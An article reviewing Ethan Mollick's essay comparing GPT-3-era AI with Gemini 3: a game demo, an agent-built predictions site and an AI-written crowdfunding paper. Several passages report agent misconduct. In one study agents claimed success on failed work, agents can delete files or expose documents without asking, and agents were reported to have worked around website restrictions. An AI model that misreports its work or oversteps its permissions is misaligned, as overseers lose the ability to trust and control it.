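# Ethan Mollick's "Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3"

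## What was the post, and what did it compare?

*Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3* is a short essay by Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. It appeared in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, on 18 November 2025, the day Google launched its AI model Gemini 3. To show how far the technology had advanced in the almost three years since ChatGPT's release, Mollick asked Gemini 3 to make a small game, a website about his past predictions, and an original research paper.

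OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020. It is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user types. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (Bialonski and Grieger, 2023), offering an updated version of that model through a free chat window. Gemini 3 reads images as well as text, writes computer programs, and can work inside software that lets it act on files and websites.

That last ability separates a chatbot from an agent, and most of the essay depends on the difference. A chatbot replies to messages with text, so someone who asks for a website gets code to save, run and repair themselves. An agent uses tools to carry out the task over many steps. It writes the files, opens a browser and checks whether the page works. An agent's abilities depend on both the model and the harness, the software that gives the model tools and a place to act. A comparison of GPT-3 in 2022 with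 Gemini 3 in 2025 therefore reflects improvements in both models and harnesses.

### Mollick and the newsletter

Mollick studied start-ups before turning to AI. Wharton's official biography, *Ethan Mollick*, lists a doctorate from MIT, a start-up that Mollick co-founded before becoming an academic, and a place in a 2014 ranking of influential people in crowdfunding, which means financing a venture with small sums from many people. Mollick now co-directs Wharton's Generative AI Labs and wrote *Co-Intelligence* (2024), a bestselling book about working with AI.

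Some of Mollick's research on AI is much stricter than anything in the newsletter. In one experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Mollick and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. According to the abstract on the Wharton page, consultants with the model completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster on a set of 18 tasks that suited it. On one task chosen to lie beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. The team called this unevenness a "jagged technological frontier", and Mollick still uses "jagged frontier" to mean that AI can be strong at one task and weak at another that looks just as hard. The Gemini 3 essay is one expert's account of trying something out, with no control group or scoring.

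The newsletter began in November 2022 as a place to discuss management papers and had over 50,000 subscribers by June 2023, according to OSV, another newsletter. More recent counts come from third-party profiles and are hard to confirm. State of AI's *Adjacent Voice* gives more than 424,000, and YesPress' *Ethan Mollick* gives 429,000. Likes are a cruder measure but are public, and the posts Mollick (2026) published between March and October drew between 787 and 2,218 each. In *Welcome to One Useful Thing*, Mollick says he writes every post himself and gets AI feedback only on finished drafts.

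Mollick's plainest statement about taking money from AI labs came five months after the Gemini essay, in a review of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Sign of the future*, Mollick (2026) wrote, "I take no money from OpenAI or any other AI lab," and added that OpenAI had not seen the post in advance. The review opens by acknowledging early access to the model. Early access isn't payment, but it helps a writer whose readers want a verdict on launch day, and a lab can stop granting it.

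### The state of things in 2022

In October 2022, when GPT-3 was two years old, The Hustle's *Can AI cure writer's block?* called its impact underwhelming. The article was prompted by Lex, a word processor in which a writer could type three plus signs and have GPT-3 suggest the next few lines. There was demand for such a tool, and Lex drew 25,000 sign-ups in a day.

GPT-3's writing was often poor. In *Change blindness*, an earlier look back, Mollick (2024) retells a challenge from *The Cyberiad*, Stanisław Lem's comic science fiction, in which a machine must compose a tragic six-line poem about a haircut, with every word beginning with S. The pseudonymous writer Gwern set GPT-3 the same task. Its poem breaks the rule with the phrase "sleeping in the attic" and makes no sense as a whole.

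A coherent comic paragraph was impressive at the time. Mollick's first newsletter post, published a few days before ChatGPT's launch, was about GPT-3. A tweet from the same month, which Mollick later showed to Gemini 3, was about a candy-powered faster-than-light drive for escaping otters. In *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*, Mollick traces the otters to a flight with a teenage daughter who loved them more than any other animal. The wifi was failing, Mollick typed "otter on a plane using wifi" into an image generator, and the phrase became a regular test of new image models.

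In *ChatGPT Is a Tipping Point for AI*, Mollick argued that earlier versions could technically do many of the same things as ChatGPT, but far worse than an average person, and that ChatGPT was often startlingly better. The fullest record of what it could do is *The Mechanical Professor* (Mollick, 2022), posted on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch. In that post, Mollick tried to hand a professor's job to the chatbot, whose name was still so unfamiliar that he called it "OpenGPT".

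Teaching went well. ChatGPT produced a usable syllabus for a twelve-session MBA course, though without page numbers for the readings, and then a final assignment, which it revised to order. It wrote opinion pieces for and against the deregulation of crowdfunding in less than a second each. It also wrote working-looking code for Stata, a statistics program, to rearrange a dataset. Research was the weak spot. When Mollick asked for the introduction to a review paper on crowdfunding, the result contained nothing particularly wrong and nothing good, and the chatbot refused to supply citations. AI could not do original research, Mollick concluded, and academics could breathe a sigh of relief, with "temporary?" in brackets. (Crowdfunding is also the subject of the data that Gemini 3 received three years later.)

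In the same post, Mollick predicted that AI would change the world much sooner and more drastically than people expected. He said it would first disrupt analytic and creative jobs that involve a lot of writing and communication, not the repetitive and dangerous work people had expected it to start with. He quoted this prediction in the 2025 Gemini essay and wrote, "I think I got that one right."

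The employment data of 2026 support about half of Mollick's prediction. *No Widespread Displacement...*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Mollick seems right about where the effects would appear first. "Much more drastically" is harder to defend, because the clearest losses are among people starting their careers and total employment has barely changed. "Disrupted" is also vague. If it includes any large change in how people do their jobs, the prediction was almost certain to come true when Mollick made it.

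### The starship game

For the opening demonstration, Mollick gave Gemini 3 a screenshot of the otter tweet and a one-line instruction to "show how far AI has come since this post by doing stuff." The instruction didn't name a product or a format. To respond, the model had to read the screenshot, work out when it was from, decide what would count as progress, and make something.

Gemini 3 dated the tweet to November 2022, wrote that people then marveled at a coherent paragraph or a silly poem, and built a "Candy-Powered FTL (faster than light) Starship Simulator". Mollick describes it as a tiny playable game in which the player uses candy power to escape otters, with small poems and a stream of joking updates. Gemini 3 wrote that AI had gone from describing the engine in 2022 to coding it, designing the interface and letting the user fly the ship in 2025.

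That is a good line but not quite accurate. ChatGPT was writing code in its first week, as Mollick's own Stata example shows. By 2025, AI could produce more code at once and put it together itself. Mollick had spelled out every variable in the Stata request and got back a fragment to run himself, whereas in 2025 he specified nothing and got back a complete, playable game. He didn't dwell on the game, telling readers they probably knew AI could do that, and moved on to the two longer jobs. The first used Antigravity, Google's new tool for agents that work by writing code.

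### Why a game and not a score

Mollick chose not to lead with benchmarks, the fixed, scored sets of tasks that launch-day reviews normally use to compare models. Mollick wrote that Gemini 3 led on most of them, but doubted whether it could beat OpenAI's $200 GPT-5 Pro. Mollick also called the benchmarking of AI progress "a mess", and noted having made this complaint many times in the newsletter. Six days earlier, Mollick (2025) had posted on the social network Bluesky about why benchmarks were becoming less useful.

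Using a demonstration rather than test scores makes sense for the newsletter's audience. Anyone can see the difference between a poem about a spaceship and a spaceship game, but few people outside the field can say what a few extra points on a reasoning test would change in their work. However, a demonstration shows what a model did once, not how often it fails, and the person who runs it also decides what to publish.

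The starship game is also incomplete as evidence of change over time, because Mollick didn't give the same prompt to an older model. For 2022, the comparison relies on an old tweet and on memory. Mollick had a better method by April 2026. For the GPT-5.5 review, Mollick gave the same prompt to a series of models, the oldest about a year old, asking for a 3D simulation of a harbour town growing over six thousand years. Mollick posted every answer in a public gallery where readers could try them. In the same review, Mollick admits that quick demonstrations were getting harder to devise because so many of AI's old weaknesses had gone.

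### Counting the three years

The title is inaccurate because its three years run from Mollick's first newsletter post, not from GPT-3's release. GPT-3 came out in June 2020, almost five and a half years before Gemini 3. Mollick had written in *Change blindness* that the model was already a couple of years old when the newsletter began.

In the closing passage Mollick says that "less than 1,000 days" separate the otter poem from Gemini 3. From ChatGPT's launch to the essay is 1,084 days, and the otter tweet is at least as old as that. A thousand days back from the essay falls on 22 February 2023, when ChatGPT had already been out for twelve weeks. (Mollick has been loose with this date before: the *Tipping Point* article puts the launch in December 2022.)

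The day count is a minor error that doesn't affect the argument. The title matters a little more, because the essay is partly about speed. Three years is fair for comparing what the public could use in November 2022 with what it could use in November 2025, and GPT-3 was what people had when Mollick started writing. But anyone who takes the title as the time it took to get from GPT-3 to Gemini 3 will greatly overestimate the pace, because GPT-3 was already more than two years old in November 2022.

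### First reactions

The essay's last paragraph spread most widely. In it, Mollick writes that the era of the chatbot is giving way to that of the "digital coworker", and that people are moving from fixing AI's mistakes to directing its work. Simon Willison, a programmer whose blog follows new AI models closely, had quoted the passage there by 7:24 that evening. Willison (2025), who reads Mollick regularly, filed it under AI agents, among other headings, and did not comment on it.

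Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, responded the next morning. Downes (2025) saw the essay as evidence against the many people who had declared that AI had stopped improving. Downes still wrote every article without AI and planned to continue, but found it hard to imagine doing anything technical without it.

Readers who commented under the essay were friendly and a bit uneasy. One asked when AI would replace Mollick in covering AI's advances. A professor of rhetoric and composition, who had followed Mollick since his early otter posts, recommended the newsletter to colleagues and students and wished that his prediction about cheating had been resolved. Programmers elsewhere were more critical, and some asked whether the research paper was any good, since its fourteen-page length didn't show its quality. Nobody seems to have objected to the dates, and Willison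 and Downes both quoted the sentence that mentions the thousand days.

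## What did the coding agent do, and what was left to the human?

For the website, Mollick asked Gemini 3 to go through every past issue of the newsletter, pick out the predictions about AI and check which had come true. Google designed Antigravity for programmers, but Mollick wrote no code for this job.

### Antigravity at launch

Antigravity gives an agent an editor for writing code, a terminal for running commands, and a web browser. In the launch announcement, Google (2025) described an agent adding a feature to a program, starting the program from the terminal, and testing the feature in the browser without a person stepping in. A separate window lets the user run and watch several agents at once.

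Someone who leaves an agent alone for an hour needs a way to find out what it did without reading the full log, which is tedious. Google has its agent produce "artifacts" for this purpose, such as a task list, a written plan, screenshots, or a browser recording. The user can comment on these as they would on a shared document, and the agent takes the comments into account as it works.

Kevin Hou, who led product engineering for Antigravity, explained its design in a launch-week talk. According to a write-up, AI Engineer's *Defying Gravity* (2025), an inbox gathers the requests that need a person, such as permission to run a terminal command. For a larger job, the agent first writes a plan, which can include open questions. If the plan has no questions, the agent may go ahead without waiting for approval, so how often the user gets a say depends partly on how often the model raises questions.

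### The "everything is code" argument

Mollick thinks it is a mistake for people who don't program to ignore a tool like this, as many would. He argues that everything a person does on a computer is ultimately code, so an AI that can work with code can do anything that someone with a computer can do. It can build a dashboard, read files, make a PowerPoint presentation or operate a website. The user gives instructions in English, and the agent writes whatever programs the job needs.

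This is convincing as a claim about which software an agent can operate, because the agent can write its own tools and nobody has to build one for each program. But an agent can operate software without using it well, and two studies from 2026 show how big the difference can be.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) set up a fictional company in Odoo, a business program that handles sales, stock, purchasing and staff records. They gave 20 jobs of increasing difficulty to a simple coding agent, which ran on either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released within a few months of Gemini 3. On easy jobs, such as choosing the cheapest supplier or creating an invoice, the agent running on Claude reliably scored above 80%. Its performance broke down as the number of constraints grew. One job allowed orders only from American suppliers. The database recorded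 each supplier's country, but the agent wrote a program that looked for words like "American" or "Northern" in the supplier's name.

The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the job properly. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback it gets. Broken code produces an error message, but Odoo shows no error when an order goes to a supplier in the wrong country. This is a problem for Mollick's argument. Even if an agent does all its office work through code, running the code only tests whether the program works. Much office work has no automatic test of whether the result is right.

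*Mind the Gap* (2026) tested newer models on a standardised exam in office software, with an hour for each task and no limit on tools. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, scored 68.8% with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's, Claude Code, scored 53.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. The reference answers scored 95.5%. The agents' programs ran successfully 98 to 99% of the time, but the agents lost marks on details such as exact colours, style names and chart layouts. The exam is probably stricter than most offices, where few managers would care about the name of a style.

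### The predictions site

Mollick gave the agent access to a folder of all the newsletter's posts. He asked it to put "an attractive list of predictions I have made about AI" on a single site and search the web to see which were right. The agent read the files, running code as it went, and wrote a plan for him to edit or approve. This was the first time it had asked him anything. Mollick was impressed by how well it had understood the request. He made a couple of small changes to the plan and let the agent continue.

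The agent then did its web research, built the site and took over Mollick's browser to confirm that the site worked. Mollick reviewed the results and suggested a few improvements, as he would have with a person. The agent prepared the site for publishing, and he put it online.

Mollick spotted no hallucinations, but he corrected some errors, most of which he attributed to judgement calls and misunderstandings of what he wanted. He had made the predictions himself, so he would probably have noticed an invented one. Checking whether they had come true was harder, because that depended on the agent's web research and some predictions, like the 2022 one about jobs, are vague. The essay gives no tally of right and wrong predictions and no examples of the corrections. If some of the judgement calls were about whether a prediction had come true, Mollick was judging the accuracy of his own predictions.

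The essay ends with a warning that an agent with access to a computer can move or delete files without asking and expose private documents to other people. Mollick expected many of these problems to shrink as companies adapted the tools for people who don't code, but he told readers to be very careful for now. This warning is hard to reconcile with the advice that non-programmers should take these tools seriously, because a request for permission to run a terminal command does little to protect someone who can't tell what the command does. Agents also don't always stop when they meet a restriction. Anthropic has since reported cases of its own agents working around restrictions on real websites.

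### From fixing to directing

Mollick wrote that Gemini 3 "still needs a manager who can guide and check it." But he saw it as a sign that the "human in the loop", the person who checks or approves an AI system's work, was changing from a "human who fixes AI mistakes" into a "human who directs AI work." He added that this might be the biggest change since ChatGPT's release.

On a programmers' forum, one reader agreed with the direction but complained of hearing the same thing for at least a year and a half, and asked when it would become unambiguously true. Another replied that it never would, because even a boss can't say whether the job is to direct subordinates or to fix their mistakes. This second reader said some requests would always need correction and others wouldn't, but that the group needing none had been growing.

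The reply is a better version of the claim than Mollick's own. On the predictions site, he both approved a plan and corrected errors. If the change is one of proportion, someone could measure it by counting how often people have to step in, but that would take more than one website.

Mollick also wrote that he felt in control of the agent's choices because it checked in with him and he could see its work. To him it felt more like managing a teammate than prompting a chatbot. That feeling came from the harness as well as the model, since Google had built the inbox and the editable plans into Antigravity. A user later complained in a post on Google's developer forum, *Restore the "Inbox" tab & Add Markdown Preview in Agent Manager*, that an update had apparently removed the inbox and that keeping track of several agents had become messy. Google has since released Antigravity 2.0, whose main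 part is a separate application for managing agents, and which can also run tasks on a schedule.

### Management as a skill

*Management as AI superpower*, posted in January 2026, two months after the Gemini essay, describes a larger trial. Students in a class at the University of Pennsylvania had four days to create a start-up. Most were on the executive MBA programme and also worked as doctors, managers or company leaders. Few had written code before. They built prototypes with Claude Code and Antigravity and used chatbots for market research and financial models. Mollick estimated that they got about ten times further towards a real start-up than earlier students had in a whole semester.

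Mollick credits the students' experience. They knew how to define a piece of work, recognise a bad financial model or medical report, and tell an agent what they wanted. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the class, because it had no comparison group of inexperienced students using the same tools.

The post also gives a rule for when to delegate, based on how long the job would take you (H), the chance that the AI's work will be good enough (p), and the time you spend giving instructions, waiting and checking the result (A). If you try the AI first and do the job yourself when it fails, the average time is A + (1 − p)H. You save pH − A on average, so delegating is worthwhile when p is greater than A/H. For a one-hour job that takes half an hour to check, the AI has to succeed more than half the time, and more often once you count the time spent writing the prompt.

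In Mollick's main example, a job would take a person seven hours, the AI has a 72% chance of success, and checking its work takes an hour. He says using the AI saves three hours on average, but his formula gives about four, so he seems to allow roughly another hour for prompting and waiting. The 72% is how often GPT-5.2 won or tied in GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compared AI work with that of experienced professionals. That isn't quite the chance that its work is good enough for you. The formula also holds only if you notice every failure. If the agent reports success even when it has failed, as it did in the Odoo study, the person checking has to catch the failure.

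A reader of the post also objected that managers often don't know exactly what they want until they have explained it to someone and seen a first attempt. The formula counts a failed attempt as wasted time, but that attempt may be how the manager works out what to ask for.

### How people use agents at work

Mollick has since cited two large studies, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, as evidence of how work with agents is changing. Each company studied use of its own product.

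Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, looked at who uses Codex and how. In the week before 11 June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users inside OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point. Mollick's summary was that a quarter of OpenAI's workers have at least four running at once every week, which sounds more like a steady habit than what the researchers measured. They recorded each person's peak in a single week and counted agents as simultaneous if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

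Outside OpenAI, about two-thirds of Codex users never ran more than one agent at a time that week. Among active users of ChatGPT or Codex, only 17.3% of those with company accounts and fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks.

Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace, because its staff know the models well and can use them without limits. The paper also describes a company-wide effort to get staff to use Codex, including training sessions, although The Next Web criticised it for not addressing whether the company encourages this. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what other firms will do on their own, but they show that lawyers and recruiters can switch to Codex within months when their employer pushes for it.

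Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to Mollick's claim, because it tried to measure who makes the decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The resulting split is close to what Mollick meant by directing. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

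The study also found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months. This is the trend we would expect if Mollick's claim is right, though it isn't a direct count of people correcting AI mistakes, since people may have written some of the broken code.

Expertise mattered more than occupation. Users who seemed to be novices at the task met Anthropic's strictest measure of success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. In sessions that produced code, software professionals succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software professionals, which seems to support Mollick's January post. However, the measure of success relied partly on users saying they had got what they wanted, and Anthropic notes that managers may simply say so more often.

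The study covers only interactive sessions. It leaves out the work that Claude Code does without a person taking part, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to the cases where people direct the least.

### The travel-time map and the nine-hour build

Mollick's view changed in June 2026, when he tested Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, before its release. One project was an isochrone map, which shows how far a traveller can get from a city in a given time. He asked for a well-researched map that covered several cities and accounted for flights, trains, driving and walking. Fable suggested copying the style of an 1881 map of travel times from London, and Mollick agreed.

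Fable then worked for several hours. It started other agents to collect train timetables, road speeds and details of more than 2,200 flights, and began writing the program while they were still working. Mollick noticed that the times for remote places such as Greenland were only estimates and told Fable to find the real ones. This time it set up groups of agents to check each other's results, and they found how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island in the Pacific.

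The larger project was a program for research in which people have to rate messy material, for example by judging how innovative an idea is. Researchers would like AI to do some of the rating but need to know how well its ratings match people's. Fable wrote a 19-page design and then spent nine and a half hours building the software. Mollick found some errors and omissions, a few of which came from the design he had asked for, and had Fable correct them. He had spent only an hour with the results and expected that bugs remained.

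With Fable, Mollick no longer felt like a manager. He compared himself to a patron who describes a work of art, pays for it and judges the result. He had felt in control of Gemini 3 because it checked in with him and he could see how it made its choices. Fable rarely checked in, and it made hundreds of small choices about the map without showing them to him. The full record was too long to be worth following. He thought better interfaces might restore some of his control, but suspected that more capable models would leave people with less to do.

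The trials also give some reason to doubt that people are moving away from fixing mistakes. Mollick gave fewer instructions than he had with Antigravity and mostly stopped steering the work while it was under way, but he still caught the estimates for Greenland and the errors in the research software. He could catch them because they were visible in the finished product or fell within his own field. A bad assumption in one of the 2,200 flights would have been much harder to find.

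### The book and after

Mollick's second book about AI, *Co-Existence*, came out on 20 October 2026. Its website (Mollick, 2026) presents it as a guide to living with machines that are sometimes, but not always, smarter than people. In a June post announcing the book, *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, he described working with AI as a relationship that people have to keep renegotiating as models improve. This is more cautious than the Gemini essay, which described a change in one direction.

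In *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, published the day the book came out, Mollick (2026) described how he had made the post's graphics. He gave a Claude agent a couple of sentences of suggestions, and it passed the work on to other agents. In minutes it produced many versions of work that would have taken him hours, including the research and citations. He picked some and gave vague reactions to others. He had planned to call the post "28 months on the exponential", but Claude caught that 30 months had passed since his first book.

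*Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice* (Arnold, 2026) summarises, for readers in education, the book's three ways of working with AI. A centaur divides the work, doing one part and checking the AI's part. A cyborg passes the work back and forth with the AI until it is hard to say who did what. A conjurer hands over a substantial task and judges the result, as Mollick did with the map. In this scheme, the human's role is partly a choice that the same person can make differently for each task. Arnold has AI turn a whole week's circulars into a briefing, but would never let it do the first reading of interview data or other qualitative data, because a researcher has to know that material first-hand.

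## Was the paper Gemini 3 wrote the work of a PhD student?

In some ways it was, according to Mollick. People in AI often say that a model has "PhD level intelligence", and Mollick tested the claim by asking Gemini 3 for a research paper in a field he knows well. He judged the result to be roughly what a competent graduate student would produce, including the weaknesses. He concluded that AI was not yet at PhD level but no longer seemed far from it.

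Mollick assigned Gemini 3 a piece of minor original research, which he considered typical work for a second-year PhD student. This is a lower standard than "the work of a PhD student" suggests, because students at that stage are still learning how to do research and most haven't started a dissertation.

### The test

Mollick gave Gemini 3 access to a folder of files from crowdfunding research he had done a decade earlier. The folder was a mess, with file names like "project_final_seriously_this_time_done.xls" and data in outdated statistical formats. He told Gemini 3 to work out the data and its structure from the Stata files, clean it, and prepare it for a new analysis. Gemini 3 did so and recovered some corrupted data.

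Mollick then asked Gemini 3 for an original paper based on the data. He told it to research the field in depth, address an important theoretical topic in entrepreneurship or business strategy, do a "sophisticated analysis" and write it up as if for a journal. Gemini 3 chose the topic itself, came up with hypotheses, tested them and produced a formatted document. After a couple of vague follow-ups ("build it out more, make it better"), Mollick had a 14-page paper.

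Mollick liked the choice of topic most. Researchers have to find an interesting question that the available data can answer, which he called one of the hardest things to teach. He was also impressed that Gemini 3 had devised its own measure of how unique a crowdfunding idea was, written and run the code for it, and checked the results. He thought the idea and many parts of the execution were good, but that some of the statistical methods needed more work, some approaches weren't the best available, and some of the theorising went further than the evidence allowed.

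When Mollick gave Gemini 3 looser suggestions, as he would a student, such as covering more of the crowdfunding research, the paper "improved tremendously".

### What the paper found

Mollick posted screenshots of the paper, and Thinking A.I.des' *Gemini 3 Pro Is Here?!* transcribes its abstract and its title, "The Distinctiveness Trade-off: Optimal Distinctiveness and Social Capital in Crowdfunding".

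Optimal distinctiveness theory began in psychology in 1991, when Marilynn Brewer proposed that people want both to belong to a group and to stand out. Management researchers have applied the idea to companies. A product that looks like all the others gets no attention, but people may not understand or trust one that looks like nothing else. If so, moderately unusual projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to proposed projects, should raise more than either close copies or very unusual ones. A graph of funding against distinctiveness would look like a hill, which researchers call an inverted U.

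Gemini 3 predicted an inverted U and tested for it on more than 30,000 Kickstarter campaigns. It reported a positive linear relationship instead, with more distinctive projects raising more money, and concluded that distinctiveness was "a premium rather than a trade-off". It also examined whether founders' social capital (their network of contacts) changed the relationship, but the abstract doesn't report the result.

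This is a respectable result, but it wasn't new. *Gaining Legitimacy by Being Different* (Täuscher, Bouncken and Pesch, 2021) had analysed 28,425 crowdfunding campaigns and found that more distinctive ones performed better. Its explanation was that being different can itself make a venture seem legitimate to crowdfunding backers.

Other researchers have found differently shaped relationships between novelty and funding. *Finding the funding sweet spot* (2022), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes a study that did find an inverted U. In *Polarized Distinctiveness*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues found a U on Indiegogo, a rival site that lets creators keep what they raise. So the question was still worth a student's time, and testing a known result on another dataset is reasonable second-year work, but it is less than the "original paper" Mollick had asked for. His request for more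 coverage of earlier research suggests that he had noticed a gap there.

### How to measure uniqueness

According to the essay, Gemini 3 used natural language processing (software that analyses text) to compare each project's description mathematically with the others. The essay doesn't name the technique, but one simple possibility is cosine similarity. For two descriptions without repeated words, this is the number of words they share divided by √(n₁ × n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the number of words in each description.

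Suppose there are three campaigns, each described in three words. The similarity of any two is the number of words they share divided by three, and a campaign's uniqueness can be one minus its average similarity to the other two.

| Description | Similarity to the other two | Average | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| pirate card game | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| zombie card game | 0.67 and 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
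| pirate radio documentary | 0.33 and 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The documentary correctly scores highest, but this method measures wording, which can mislead. An "undead deck-building contest" shares no words with the zombie card game, so it would score as completely different even though the products are nearly the same. More advanced methods compare meanings and would probably detect the similarity, but even they can score an ordinary product as unusual because its description is odd.

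Using text to study crowdfunding wasn't new either, since text analysis is among the keywords of the 2021 paper by Täuscher and colleagues. Mollick was impressed that Gemini 3 thought of the approach without a hint.

### What an inverted U requires

To look for a hill, a researcher can fit the equation

funding = a + bD + cD²

where D is distinctiveness. The curve bends downwards only if c is negative. Its peak is at D = −b/(2c), and that point has to lie inside the data, with enough campaigns on both sides. If b is 6 and c is −5, the peak is at 0.6. If c is −2, the peak moves to 1.5, which no campaign can reach on a scale that stops at 1. Funding would then rise more and more slowly but never fall.

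A straight-line fit can slope upwards even when funding peaks and then falls as distinctiveness increases. With a = 0, b = 6 and c = −5, campaigns with distinctiveness scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 raise 1.0, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.6 thousand dollars. The best straight line through those four points slopes upwards, even though funding falls after 0.6. The positive linear result therefore counts against the theory only if Gemini 3 also tested the squared term and found no peak within the data. The abstract doesn't mention such a test.

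It doesn't mention the size of the effect either. With 30,000 campaigns, a correlation of 0.012 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though it would explain less than 0.02% of the variation in funding. Mollick may have had problems like these in mind when he said the statistics needed work, but he didn't go into detail.

### Objections to the test

The blogger who typed out the abstract noticed that it rejects the trade-off stated in the title. This is a small fault, since a paper can be named after the theory it tests, and a question mark would have fixed this title. But Gemini 3 spotted the contradiction itself when the blogger asked it to criticise the page, so it was evidently able to find the mistake but hadn't done so while writing. Thinking A.I.des concluded that the quality of AI work depends on how attentive the user is, which seems right for a model that doesn't review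 its own drafts unless asked.

Mollick's vague follow-ups, such as "Make it better", contain no ideas about crowdfunding, so the content still came from Gemini 3. But he was telling the model that the draft wasn't good enough, and it takes some expertise to know when to stop asking. Supervisors push students in the same way, so the comparison with a student still holds. We know less about what someone outside the field would have got, because that person might have accepted the first draft, and the essay doesn't show the earlier drafts.

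The same blogger asked why Mollick hadn't given the task to the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he had ranked as the weakest of the major models only a week earlier. Without that comparison, the blogger wrote, the test measured "capability discovery, not capability improvement". This is a good objection to crediting Gemini 3 in particular, since the older model might have produced a similar paper. It matters less for the essay's three-year comparison, because in 2022 ChatGPT had struggled with just the introduction to such a paper, and it doesn't affect whether Gemini 3's paper was any good.

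The only expert judgment of the paper is Mollick's own. He is well qualified to give it, having published on crowdfunding since at least 2014, and he was open about the paper's faults. But he described them so generally that readers can't tell whether the statistics lacked a routine check or used the wrong test.

Outside experts can be much harsher. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two researchers who had each written a machine-learning paper reviewed papers by AI agents. On a scale from 1 to 6, one gave a 2 ("Reject") and the other a 1 ("Strong Reject"). Both said that the experiments were poorly motivated, that nothing was new and that the prose was very hard to follow. But they were applying the standards of a top conference, which most second-year students would also fail to meet.

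Editors in Mollick's field have also been unimpressed by papers with a lot of AI-written text. *More Versus Better* (2026), by an AI task force at the journal *Organization Science*, found that submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT's release while the quality of the writing had declined. Newport reports in *Easy is Overrated* that the journal rejected nearly 70% of heavily AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44% of papers written without AI. It eventually accepted 3.2% of papers with high AI use and 12% of those with low use. The editors made these decisions without knowing how much AI the authors had used. But the task force measured AI-written text, not AI-run analysis, and weaker researchers may rely on AI more.

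### The GPT-5.5 paper

Mollick tried a similar task in April 2026 with hundreds of anonymised crowdfunding files that he had never got around to writing a paper about. He asked GPT-5.5 in Codex to sort out the data, find a new and interesting hypothesis, test it and write an academic paper with a literature review. He then had GPT-5.5 Pro, a more capable version of the model, comment on the paper, and he gave those comments to Codex. The job took four prompts, and he never edited the text.

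This time Mollick found that the references and statistics were all real. He complained that the hypothesis was "not that interesting" and that the usual doubts about causation remained, despite the sophisticated methods the AI had used to address them. Such doubts are hard to avoid with this kind of data, because founders choose how to run their campaigns. A feature associated with success may just be one that better founders tend to choose.

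Mollick said he would have been very happy to get this paper from a second-year PhD project. He had judged Gemini 3's work by the same standard in November, when he liked the idea but criticised the statistics. The April paper had sound statistics but a dull idea. One reader commented on One Useful Thing that the remaining gap was between "execution and judgment", and suggested that more computing power might not close it.

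We can't tell from the two trials how much of the difference came from the models, because the prompts, files and software all differed, and only the GPT-5.5 paper had a second model reviewing it. "Second-year project" is also a loose standard, since it covers both a draft with shaky statistics and one that would please a supervisor.

### The Fable paper

In June, Mollick wrote on One Useful Thing that Claude Fable 5 had produced, from one prompt and one piece of feedback, the most sophisticated social science paper he had seen from an AI. He didn't compare it to a second-year project. *Verdicts, Not Evidence* (2026) names the model as its author and draws on Mollick's survey of 9,322 Kickstarter creators.

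Fable pre-registered the study, writing down its hypotheses and methods before testing them, which makes it harder to pass off a lucky pattern as a prediction. It predicted that founders who had launched a campaign to find out whether there was demand would respond more strongly to the result than other founders. They would update their beliefs more and, if the campaign did well, be more likely to go full-time, set up a company or hire people. Fable put the chance of being right about the direction at 70% for beliefs and 65% for commitment. Both estimated effects were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero, and the paper reports this plainly.

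The main finding came from exploring the data afterwards. Founders' confidence that they could fund another campaign jumped by about half a standard deviation when they reached their goal, and levelled off once they had raised about 125% of it. Their commitment to the venture instead rose with the total amount they raised. The pattern held in both random halves of the data, and most of it held in 548 smaller projects that Fable had kept out of the earlier analysis.

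The body of the paper clearly labels this finding as exploratory, but the abstract opens with it and omits that label, and the title page describes the work as a "pre-registered analysis". A reader who had GPT-5.5 Pro review the paper reported that the model recommended a major revision, mainly because the strongest claims weren't the registered ones and several central concepts were fragile.

The paper also goes further than its evidence in places, which was one of Mollick's complaints about Gemini 3. It says founders are "provably discarding" information about demand, but the survey asked whether they would succeed with another campaign of similar size. A founder who beat the goal by half and one who raised four times the goal can both be confident of that, so similar answers don't prove that either ignored the difference. Fable did check that most founders hadn't given the highest possible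 answer, and it lists relying on a single question as a limitation.

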